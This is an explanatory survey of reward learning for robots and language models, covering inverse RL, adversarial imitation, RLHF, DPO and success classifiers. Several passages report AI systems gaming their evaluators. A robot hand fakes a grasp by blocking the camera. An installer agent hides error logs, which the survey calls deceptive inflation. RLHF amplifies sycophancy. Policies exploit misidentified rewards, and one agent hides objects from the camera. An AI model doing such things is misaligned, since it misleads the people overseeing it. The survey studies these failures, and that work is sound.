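People make systematic errors as well as random ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes only random errors cannot determine whether she wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

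Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this difficulty is fundamental. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can explain it in several ways:

- The planner produces π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero.
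- The planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner is the true one with its goals reversed, and the reward is −R.

Under the last explanation, the operator wants the block anywhere but on the plate and is extremely bad at getting what she wants. This explanation fits all her demonstrations and anything else she might do. Observing her on more tasks therefore doesn't necessarily help, though it could help distinguish between possible rewards if she were known to be optimal.

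When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue that this remedy doesn't work here. First, anyone with a program for the policy can turn it into one of the first three explanations by adding a few lines. Any correct pair must generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than these three. Reversing the true pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. Second, they argue that a reasonable pair, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the first three. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

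The first step is close to a proof, given a sensible programming language. The second is weaker, and its conclusion is stated as a conjecture. A reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because human behaviour is complex too. If something like goals and planning produces what people do, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both, and the other explanations would be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. It resembles an argument that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, since one could always write a "law" that lists every event, yet many people think simplicity can separate them.

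One answer is that physicists have a clear division between laws and initial conditions, whereas nobody knows whether the brain divides goals from planning in a similar way. If someone pays more for better chocolate, whether that is a preference or a bias is partly a judgement about her, and her behaviour alone may not settle it. The doubts about the second step also don't affect the reversed pair, because its program is so close in length to the true one that simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between them.

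The modest assumption that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of answer. They conclude that an algorithm needs some assumptions about rationality that it can't learn from observation alone, and they hope that a few will be enough.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that it is close to optimal or that its rewards are known for some tasks. A neural network learned how the agent plans, and the algorithm used the network to infer the unknown rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated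 planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed in *Human irrationality* that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational was sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations altogether. With the correct model of the person's biases, however, a biased demonstrator could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. For example, an operator who never tips the glass shows only that she would rather not. If she tips it occasionally, and we know how careless she is, we can also infer how much she minds.

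### Learning from raw images

All the examples so far use a short list of features or states. With camera images, a network has to learn which details matter from the same few demonstrations it uses to infer the goal, and many of those details have nothing to do with the task.

Tucker and colleagues tested AIRL on video games, whose images contain about 75 times as many numbers as the input for one of the harder simulated robot tasks of the time. They first trained an expert on each game's true score and recorded eight of its trajectories. They then trained a discriminator and a policy from these recordings, using the score only to evaluate the resulting policy.

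Plain AIRL with image-processing networks never did better than random play on Atari games. The researchers suspected that the discriminator was memorising the recordings. In each round, it compared only the learner's latest 1,024 steps with an equal number from the expert. They therefore trained the discriminator on more data, including steps from earlier versions of the policy, and rescaled the reward to keep its average and spread constant. In some runs, they also compressed the images into a short list of numbers before giving them to the discriminator.

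In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions played about as well as the expert. The larger dataset helped most, and compression made no difference. In the Atari racing game Enduro, plain AIRL scored zero and the versions with more data scored some points, compared with over 400 for the expert. The learned policies accelerated and stayed on the road but hadn't learned to avoid other cars.

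To test for memorisation, the researchers showed the discriminator new recordings of the same expert. If the learner plays like the expert, the discriminator should mistake about half of these frames for the learner's. An error rate above 50% indicates memorisation, and larger datasets reduced this rate sharply in both games. In Enduro, 1,024 compressed frames gave a lower error rate than about 16,000 raw ones. But more data improved the policy's score more than compression did, so memorisation probably wasn't the only problem.

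The discriminator can also rely on a real but irrelevant difference. Suppose the operator recorded her demonstrations in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon. The discriminator can then separate her images from the robot's perfectly by the brightness of the table. If D is 0.01 for every afternoon image, the reward log D is −4.6 whether or not the block is on the plate, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Causal confusion in cloning is similar, but there the irrelevant detail predicts the operator's action instead of whether the image came from her.

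Konrad Zolna and colleagues studied this failure in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. Their discriminators learned to recognise the expert's recordings by visual details unrelated to the task, which made the reward uninformative. To fix this, they constrained the discriminator so that it could not tell expert from learner in images that show no task behaviour, such as those from the start of an episode. The discriminator would then be unable to rely on lighting, which is already visible in the first frame. Someone still has to choose the images that show no task behaviour.

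### Learning from the state of the room

A room that someone has lived in contains some information about their preferences, even without a recording of what they did. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. A method from 2019 used this idea in small grid worlds, where a program could consider every possible past. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the method to larger simulations with an algorithm called Deep RLSP.

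The algorithm starts from an observed state s₀ and a guess at the reward, which is again a weighted sum of features. It then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from s₀ to find out what a person with this reward might have done to get there, and add up the features along the way.
2. Simulate forwards from the start of that imagined past, using the policy that fits the current reward, and add up the features again.
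3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward simulation, and lower the others.

If the current guess is that the person likes broken vases, the forward simulation breaks the vase, but the backward simulation can't, because the vase is intact at the end of it. Step 3 therefore raises the weight for an intact vase.

Simulating backwards requires two more networks, one that predicts the previous action and one that predicts the previous state. The features come from a network trained to compress and reconstruct states. Lindner and colleagues didn't use a freely trained network for the reward, because a single state contains too little information. Such a network could learn to output 1 for s₀ and 0 for every other state.

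They tested the algorithm on simulated bodies, using states from a policy trained on the true reward. They compared it with GAIL, which also received the actions, and with a simple rule that rewards states whose features resemble the average of the observed states' features. The table shows average scores with ten observed states.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Average features | GAIL |
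|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful on every task, but the simple rule did about as well or better on the last three. Running seems easy to infer from a single state, because these states include the speed of each joint. The backward simulation helped more with unusual skills. From one state of a two-legged running figure balanced on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance in a similar way, though the figure sometimes fell over. The simple rule didn't learn to do this. The researchers judged these results by watching videos.

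None of these experiments used camera images, and a photograph wouldn't show the joint speeds. In the pendulum task, the algorithm needed recordings of an expert as well as the single state, because a pendulum under random control falls before the networks can learn what balancing looks like.

The current state can also be misleading. Lindner and colleagues point out that a messy room may belong to someone who is too busy to tidy it. The algorithm must again separate the person's goals from their limitations, with even less evidence. A shared room also reflects several people's preferences, while the algorithm assumes one person.

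### Demonstrations as guidance

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write that inverse reinforcement learning is hard to use on real robots because it often depends on predefined features, strong assumptions or many demonstrations. They add that reward networks trained on large collections of robot videos can give different scores to scenes that look different but mean the same thing for the task.

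Their own system, FLORA, learns from five demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions rather than scoring the pixels directly. A language model then writes a short program that estimates progress from the positions of these points, and a numerical search sets the program's thresholds and weights. For the red block, such a program might first measure the distance from gripper to block and then from block to plate. Pretrained vision models thus supply something like the coordinates that the one-line reward needed.

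Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on eight simulated tasks and three real ones, including opening a box and unscrewing a light bulb. They report that it ranked attempts better than other learned rewards and sped up training. The same reward worked without retraining when they changed the objects, their positions or the camera angle.

FLORA needs much less from the demonstrations than classical inverse reinforcement learning. The program's output serves only as the potential in a shaping reward, so a separate signal still has to define success. Xu and colleagues claim that this design eliminates reward hacking, but the guarantee for the shaping doesn't extend to the success signal.

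## Learning a reward from comparisons

Someone who can't steer the robot arm or write a test for success can still watch two of its attempts and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train a reward model from such choices, and most later work builds on this method.

Comparing two clips of a behavior is easier than demonstrating the behavior or defining it. Few people could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, or choose the variables and thresholds that define one. To compare two clips, a person only has to notice which looks more like a backflip. She also doesn't have to apply a rating scale consistently over time. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

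### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice between two clips doesn't say how much better one is, but reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual link is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each clip has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person will choose either one is 50%. If one clip scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that the person will choose it is 73%, and with a 2-point lead it is 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as 103 and 102. Elo ratings in chess are used to predict the winner of a game in the same way.

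The score of a clip is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to its steps. As with the photograph classifier, the loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave clip 1 a probability of 73%, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if the person chose clip 2.

This is the same noisy rationality that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes, but the person chooses between two trajectories rather than among all possible ones, so the denominator has only two terms. Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons from someone who fits the model determine the return of every trajectory, up to one constant added to all of them. On the slippery plate, a person's preference for the block landing over the block sliding off answers a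 question that demonstrations left open.

The constant can still cause trouble if all clips have the same length, because the comparisons then can't reveal an extra 0.1 of reward on every step. Suppose an episode ends when the block is on the plate, success is worth 1, and there is no discounting. With the extra 0.1, finishing in 20 steps earns 3, while finishing in 100 earns 11. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to an average of zero and made episodes continue regardless of what the agent did. They removed the early endings because an ending can give the agent information about the task, rather than to fix this problem.

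### Training on clips

The method trains the policy and the reward model at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the reward model's output.
2. The program takes pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour. A person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't tell.
3. The program trains the reward model on these answers, and the policy continues with the updated reward.

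Christiano and colleagues averaged the outputs of several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs. The predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scoring option is then 84% when the scores differ by 2, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

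Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, human answers worked better than the game's score with the same learning algorithm, because people preferred any progress towards overtaking a car. This gave the agent something to learn from before it could overtake. The results with human answers come from one run per task, so small differences are weak evidence.

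The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

The designers still had to say what they wanted. For one walking robot, they told contractors to prefer movement to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. These instructions are much easier to write than a rule over pixels, but like a written reward, they can leave out something the designers want.

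In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, using a program that answered according to the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early clips, and no later comparisons corrected it. People therefore need to keep comparing clips as the policy changes.

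People also may not compare clips by total reward. Suppose one clip starts with the block just above the plate and the robot fumbles the release, while the other starts with the block far away and shows an excellent approach. A person may prefer the second clip even though the first stays closer to success throughout. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a preference as a judgement of how far each behaviour fell short of what was possible. It reports better results than existing methods on maths problems and human preference data.

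### Comparisons of text

With text, a person compares two responses to the same prompt. The reward model r(x, y) assigns a single score to response y given prompt x, and the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3. Labellers compared outputs for a set of prompts, including some that users had submitted, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the model on the learned reward. Labellers found that the resulting InstructGPT models gave more appropriate answers than GPT-3 and followed explicit constraints more reliably. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

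RLHF on text usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, π_ref. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best policy has an exact formula, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But we can rearrange the formula to give the reward:

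r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. If y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the other, the loss is −log P, where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference

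β log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)].

With β = 0.1, predicting 73% agreement requires the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For a 100-token response, this requires making each token only about 10% more likely.

The paper reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO) did as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well a DPO policy handles unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward model. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody corrects the new kinds of answer the policy starts to give.

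In 2026, developers combine RLHF with other methods. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside program checks for maths and code, and rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a language model assesses one at a time. Rubric methods can use comparisons too. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, using pairs of responses for which the preferred one is known. A model can also label the comparisons in place of a person.

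In robotics, *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes systems that learn from the preferences of people or of teacher models. Others train a reward by ranking video frames by when they occur, which assumes that later frames show more progress.

### When no clip shows success

A person can't express a preference for landing a spacecraft if none of the clips comes close to showing a landing. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* reports three runs of Christiano and colleagues' method on Lunar Lander, each with 15 minutes of human time. Only one run produced a successful policy. In the other two, the spacecraft learned to hover, and the user never had an informative choice to make.

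To address this, the researchers propose letting the user steer the exploration. They first trained four simple skills: stabilise the craft, fly left, fly right, and drop with the engines off. At each point in a demonstration, the user saw a short preview of what each skill would do next and chose the best one. Each choice also counted as a set of comparisons between the chosen preview and the others. Eight demonstrated episodes, or about 15 minutes of work, were enough to train a policy that landed successfully more than 90% of the time, and all three runs worked.

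But the comparison isn't quite fair, because defining the four skills had already taken about an hour, and Christiano and colleagues' method might have succeeded more often with that extra time. One success in three runs is also only a rough estimate of its reliability. The explanation is still convincing, because choosing the most informative pair of clips doesn't help if every clip shows hovering.

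### Accurate reward models with the wrong cause

A reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still teach the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated attempts of varying quality and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of them. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

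| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave worse policies higher scores than better ones, so the fault was in the reward, not the reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

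In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Suppose the reward is the spoon's position along that line, so that a spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth scores −5 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0. This reward ranks all the attempts from the front correctly. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth scores +10, so the robot learns to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, higher joint speeds were slightly correlated with higher rewards, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any training example.

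This resembles the cloned driver that relied on the brake light. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the problem as causal confusion in a reward instead of a policy. As with cloning, testing on held-out data doesn't reveal it. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

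Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy but didn't fix the feeding policy, because the feeding reward needs the position of the spoon. For the itching task, adding an input indicating whether the robot had scratched properly helped greatly, but someone then has to write most of the criterion by hand. A penalty for leaving the range of behaviour in the training data made performance worse, because the policy also learned to exploit the penalty.

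Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains. A person who saw the spoon behind the patient's head would presumably object. The endless rallies in Pong support this remedy, but Tien and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of it. In their main experiments, they collected all the comparisons beforehand, so the results apply more to methods that use a fixed dataset than to Christiano and colleagues' full loop.

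### What the evaluator can't see

Human evaluators can also give wrong answers because the video leaves out information they need. OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

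Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed such cases mathematically. Let G(s) be the true return of a trajectory s, and o(s) what the evaluator sees of it. She has a belief B(s′ | o) about which trajectories could have produced that observation, and judges by the expected return under this belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′), summed over the possible trajectories s′.

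Ordinary RLHF assumes that the human evaluator sees everything. So with unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the policy to look good to her.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The evaluator sees only a log. The return is 1 for installing only the drivers, 11 for installing both, −4 if CUDA fails, and −5 if it fails and the agent suppresses the error message. A log that doesn't mention CUDA can mean that the agent stopped after the drivers or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure has probability q, their estimate of the return for this log is (1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q. When q is below 5/6, this is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so the agent gets a higher estimated return by hiding the error.

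The table shows average returns for a trusting evaluator (q = 0.5) when CUDA installs 50% of the time, and for a suspicious one (q = 0.9) when CUDA installs 10% of the time.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True return, trusting case | Apparent return, trusting case | True return, suspicious case | Apparent return, suspicious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
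| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting evaluator, the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the optimal one because the evaluator overestimates it more. With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop, but stopping looks like hiding a failure, so it tries an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, in which the evaluator underestimates the agent less than if it had stopped, but the true return is lower.

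They proved that the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy, when three conditions hold. Each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO learns from the same comparisons.

One remedy is to account for the evaluator's belief when training the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The method found the best policy in three, although they attribute one success to luck. It failed with the trusting evaluator in the table. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons can't show how much the evaluator would value each outcome separately. The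 reward model may therefore overvalue a successful installation with error messages turned off.

The method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which is hard to find out and differs between people. Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes about the belief cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided the comparisons would determine the return if the belief were known exactly. They also suggest combining judgements from partial views, which take little effort to collect, with some from full views, which take more.

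### Disagreement and flattery

Most RLHF methods combine everyone's comparisons into one reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer a detailed answer and 40% prefer a short one. The Bradley–Terry model gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, the same as if each person picked the detailed answer 60% of the time. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the formula for the best policy makes the detailed answer (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely as the short one, so the trained model gives the detailed answer 98% of the time.

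In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learned several reward functions instead of one. In this example, 60% of the functions should prefer the detailed answer and 40% the short one. They proved that a small set of functions can represent many patterns of disagreement, and in their experiments the learned functions matched the actual split between people more closely. Each function leads to a different policy, so someone still has to decide which policy a given user gets.

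Some disagreement may not reflect different values, because people sometimes answer without having any underlying preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues. In those cases, a separate reward function for each side would preserve noise. Outsiders also have trouble telling whose preferences a model learned, because developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

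People can also agree on a poor criterion. Longer answers tend to look more helpful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data that found people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Training can amplify even a slight bias. Suppose people choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that agrees half the time, the best policy agrees in 88% of its answers.

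*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this path from biased comparisons to a biased reward and then to a more flattering policy. It proposes a constraint that stops training from making the model agree with users more often, while otherwise changing the trained policy as little as possible. The constraint doesn't remove any flattery the model already had before training.

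## Learning a reward from examples of success

A user can compare two failed attempts at putting the red block on the blue plate and rank them, even if nobody has seen the robot succeed. She can also easily show what success looks like. She puts the block on the plate by hand, takes a picture with the robot's camera, moves the block a little and takes another. She can collect 80 such pictures before the robot has moved.

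Pictures of the finished job show the robot only the result, so it has to find its own way there. Demonstrations also show how to do the task, but they require someone who can do it, often with the robot's own arm. Pictures of success also set a fixed standard, whereas comparisons only rank attempts and can't show whether the best one is good enough.

### A classifier as the reward

To use the pictures, a programmer trains a classifier to separate them from pictures of other situations. The classifier's probability of success then serves as the reward, usually as a logarithm:

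r(o) = log p(success | o).

Eighty pictures can express more than a single goal image because they can show the block in different places on the plate and in different light. The classifier can then learn that neither the exact position nor the brightness matters. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had a robot put a book on a shelf with several empty slots. Their examples showed the book in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest one. With a single goal image, it would have had to use the same slot every time.

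However, the pictures don't show the route. If a glass is outside the camera's view, the robot loses no reward for knocking it over.

### Pictures that the classifier wrongly accepts

The user supplies only successes, so the failures have to come from another source, such as an untrained policy that moves the arm at random. In most pictures taken while it runs, the block is on the table and the arm is in the air. The classifier can separate these from the user's pictures just by detecting red surrounded by blue, and this may give the right answer on every picture kept out of training.

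As the policy learns, the camera starts to show new situations. At some point the arm holds the block high above the plate, and the picture again shows red surrounded by blue. A person could tell from the block's larger size that it isn't on the plate, but the classifier's training data contained no such failure. If the classifier gives this picture a 0.99 probability of success, the policy gets almost no additional reward for lowering the block.

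A policy can exploit a classifier's errors even when they are rare. If the classifier wrongly accepts one picture in 1,000, a robot that takes 6,200 steps will encounter about six such pictures by chance, and training then makes the actions that led to them more likely. Singh and colleagues point out that the danger comes from false successes, because training pushes the policy toward high scores.

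### Adding the policy's own pictures

Fu and colleagues' method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), keeps updating the classifier while the policy trains. It follows the same steps as adversarial imitation, but the classifier is trained to distinguish the policy's pictures from the user's examples of success rather than from full demonstrations. Once the arm starts holding the block above the plate, pictures of it doing so become training examples of failure, and their score falls.

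But the policy's successful pictures also count as failures. Suppose each training batch has equal numbers of pictures from both sources. If a picture x makes up a share q(x) of the user's pictures and m(x) of the policy's, the best possible classifier outputs

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + m(x)).

| Picture | Share of user's pictures | Share of policy's pictures | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the plate, policy never succeeds | 1% | 0% | 1 |
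| Block on the plate, policy succeeds half the time | 1% | 0.5% | 0.67 |
| Block on the plate, policy always succeeds | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Block held above the plate | 0% | 1% | 0 |

When the policy's pictures match the user's, a picture of success is equally likely to have come from either source, so the ideal output is one half. This is still higher than the 0 for holding the block in the air, but it no longer means a 50% chance of success.

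Fu and colleagues use a classifier of the same form as in AIRL, so its learned part can still give success a higher score after the classifier's output, D, has settled at one half.

They also let the designer choose when success has to occur. Suppose one policy has a 0.5 probability of success at each of three steps, while another has probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. The first policy is more likely to succeed at every step (0.125 compared with about 0.0001), but the second is more likely to succeed at least once (0.990 compared with 0.875). Success at least once is the right criterion for putting a block on a plate. In a simulated running task, the agent came within 0.97 of the target at its closest under this criterion, compared with 2.01 when success had to occur at every step.

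The calculation can be misleading because it treats the classifier's uncertainty at each step as an independent chance of success. If the classifier gives a picture of a hovering block a 0.5 probability of success, holding that pose for ten steps raises the calculated probability of at least one success to 0.999, though the block never touches the plate.

The table below shows the average final distance to the goal on three simulated tasks when the agent had to succeed at least once. The fixed classifier used failures from a random policy. The last column is for an agent that received a reward of 1 whenever it was truly in the goal region.

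| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a target on four legs | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push an object, from images and joint readings | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On the last two tasks, agents trained with VICE did better than agents trained on the true success signal, probably because VICE's graded scores guided them before they reached the goal. There were only five runs of each, and the walking results varied widely.

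### Asking for a few labels

Collecting thousands of success pictures is a lot of work for a user. Singh and colleagues started with 80 per task and had the robot request more labels during training. At fixed intervals, the program picks the highest-scoring picture since the last request, because it is the most likely to be a false success, and the user marks it as a success or a failure. In the version combined with VICE, a confirmed success joins the user's examples. A failure needs no action, because VICE already treats the policy's pictures as failures.

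They tested this on a real robot arm that received only camera images of 84 by 84 pixels. Success rates are from 10 trials.

| Task | Labels requested | Training time | VICE with labels | Labels only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
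| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The exact success rates are uncertain with only ten trials. A policy that succeeds 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time. But the fixed classifier failed on all three tasks, so the advantage of updating it is clear.

The cloth task also shows why the reward had to be based on images. With a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper to its final position, the robot moved the gripper there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

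Singh and colleagues also had to keep the classifier's scores from jumping abruptly between 0 and 1, which would have made the reward sparse. They trained it on blends of two pictures, with the labels blended in the same proportion, so a blend of 30% success and 70% failure gets the label 0.3. Blending helped considerably on two of three simulated tasks and hurt slightly on the third.

Extra labels don't solve the overhead camera's visibility problem, because a hovering block and a placed one still produce identical pictures.

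### Treating the policy's pictures as unlabelled

VICE labels the policy's pictures as failures, but more of them show success as the policy improves. The network can then lower its loss only by finding irrelevant differences, such as the lighting, between these successful pictures and the examples of success. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) instead treats the policy's pictures as an unlabelled mixture in which a proportion η are successes.

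Nobody has marked which pictures are failures, but their contribution to the loss can still be calculated. Let L⁻ be the average loss when the label is "failure" and L⁺ the average loss when it is "success". If the user's pictures are representative of the policy's successes, then

(1 − η) · L⁻(policy's failures) = L⁻(policy's pictures) − η · L⁻(user's pictures).

The classifier minimises the right-hand side plus η · L⁺(user's pictures).

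Suppose η is 0.5, so half of the policy's pictures show successes, and the classifier gives 0.9 to successes and 0.1 to failures. With the label "failure", each success has a loss of 2.30 and each failure has a loss of 0.11, for an average of 1.20. Subtracting the successes' share, half of 2.30, leaves 0.05, which is the share from real failures. The loss therefore no longer penalises the classifier for recognising the policy's successes, and the ideal output for a success returns from one half to 1.

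A large network can make the difference negative by memorising the user's pictures, which makes the subtracted term too large. A real average loss can't be negative, so Xu and Denil limit how far the difference can fall.

The experiments used simulated robot arms, with frames from expert demonstrations as the success examples. In a lifting task, an ordinary adversarial classifier gradually stopped recognising new recordings of the expert, while the corrected one kept accepting them. The corrected method also learned to stack a red cube on a blue one much better than the ordinary method, though not perfectly.

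The designer has to choose η without knowing the true proportion, which also changes during training. In the lifting task, the classifier rejected nearly everything when η was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high. A fixed value of 0.5 worked best there, but Xu and Denil say the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

They also used the correction to detect pictures on which a separate reward model was unreliable. Without it, the agent in the stacking task learned to hide all the objects from the camera, which the reward model scored highly. The corrected classifier classified these pictures as unlike the reward model's training data, and the system set the reward to zero.

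### Distance to a goal in a learned representation

Another approach doesn't need examples of failure. The user supplies a goal picture g, and a pretrained network φ turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. The reward is the negative distance between the two lists:

r(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

This can work better than raw pixel distance or Edwards and colleagues' comparison of edges if the network's training makes distances reflect progress on the task.

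In *VIP*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained such a representation entirely on videos of people. Their training objective uses the order of frames over long stretches of video and encourages the representation to change smoothly from one frame to the next. Distance in this representation can serve as a reward for a new robot task without further training. They report that VIP did better than earlier pretrained representations in many experiments, and that a real robot could learn from a handful of recorded trajectories.

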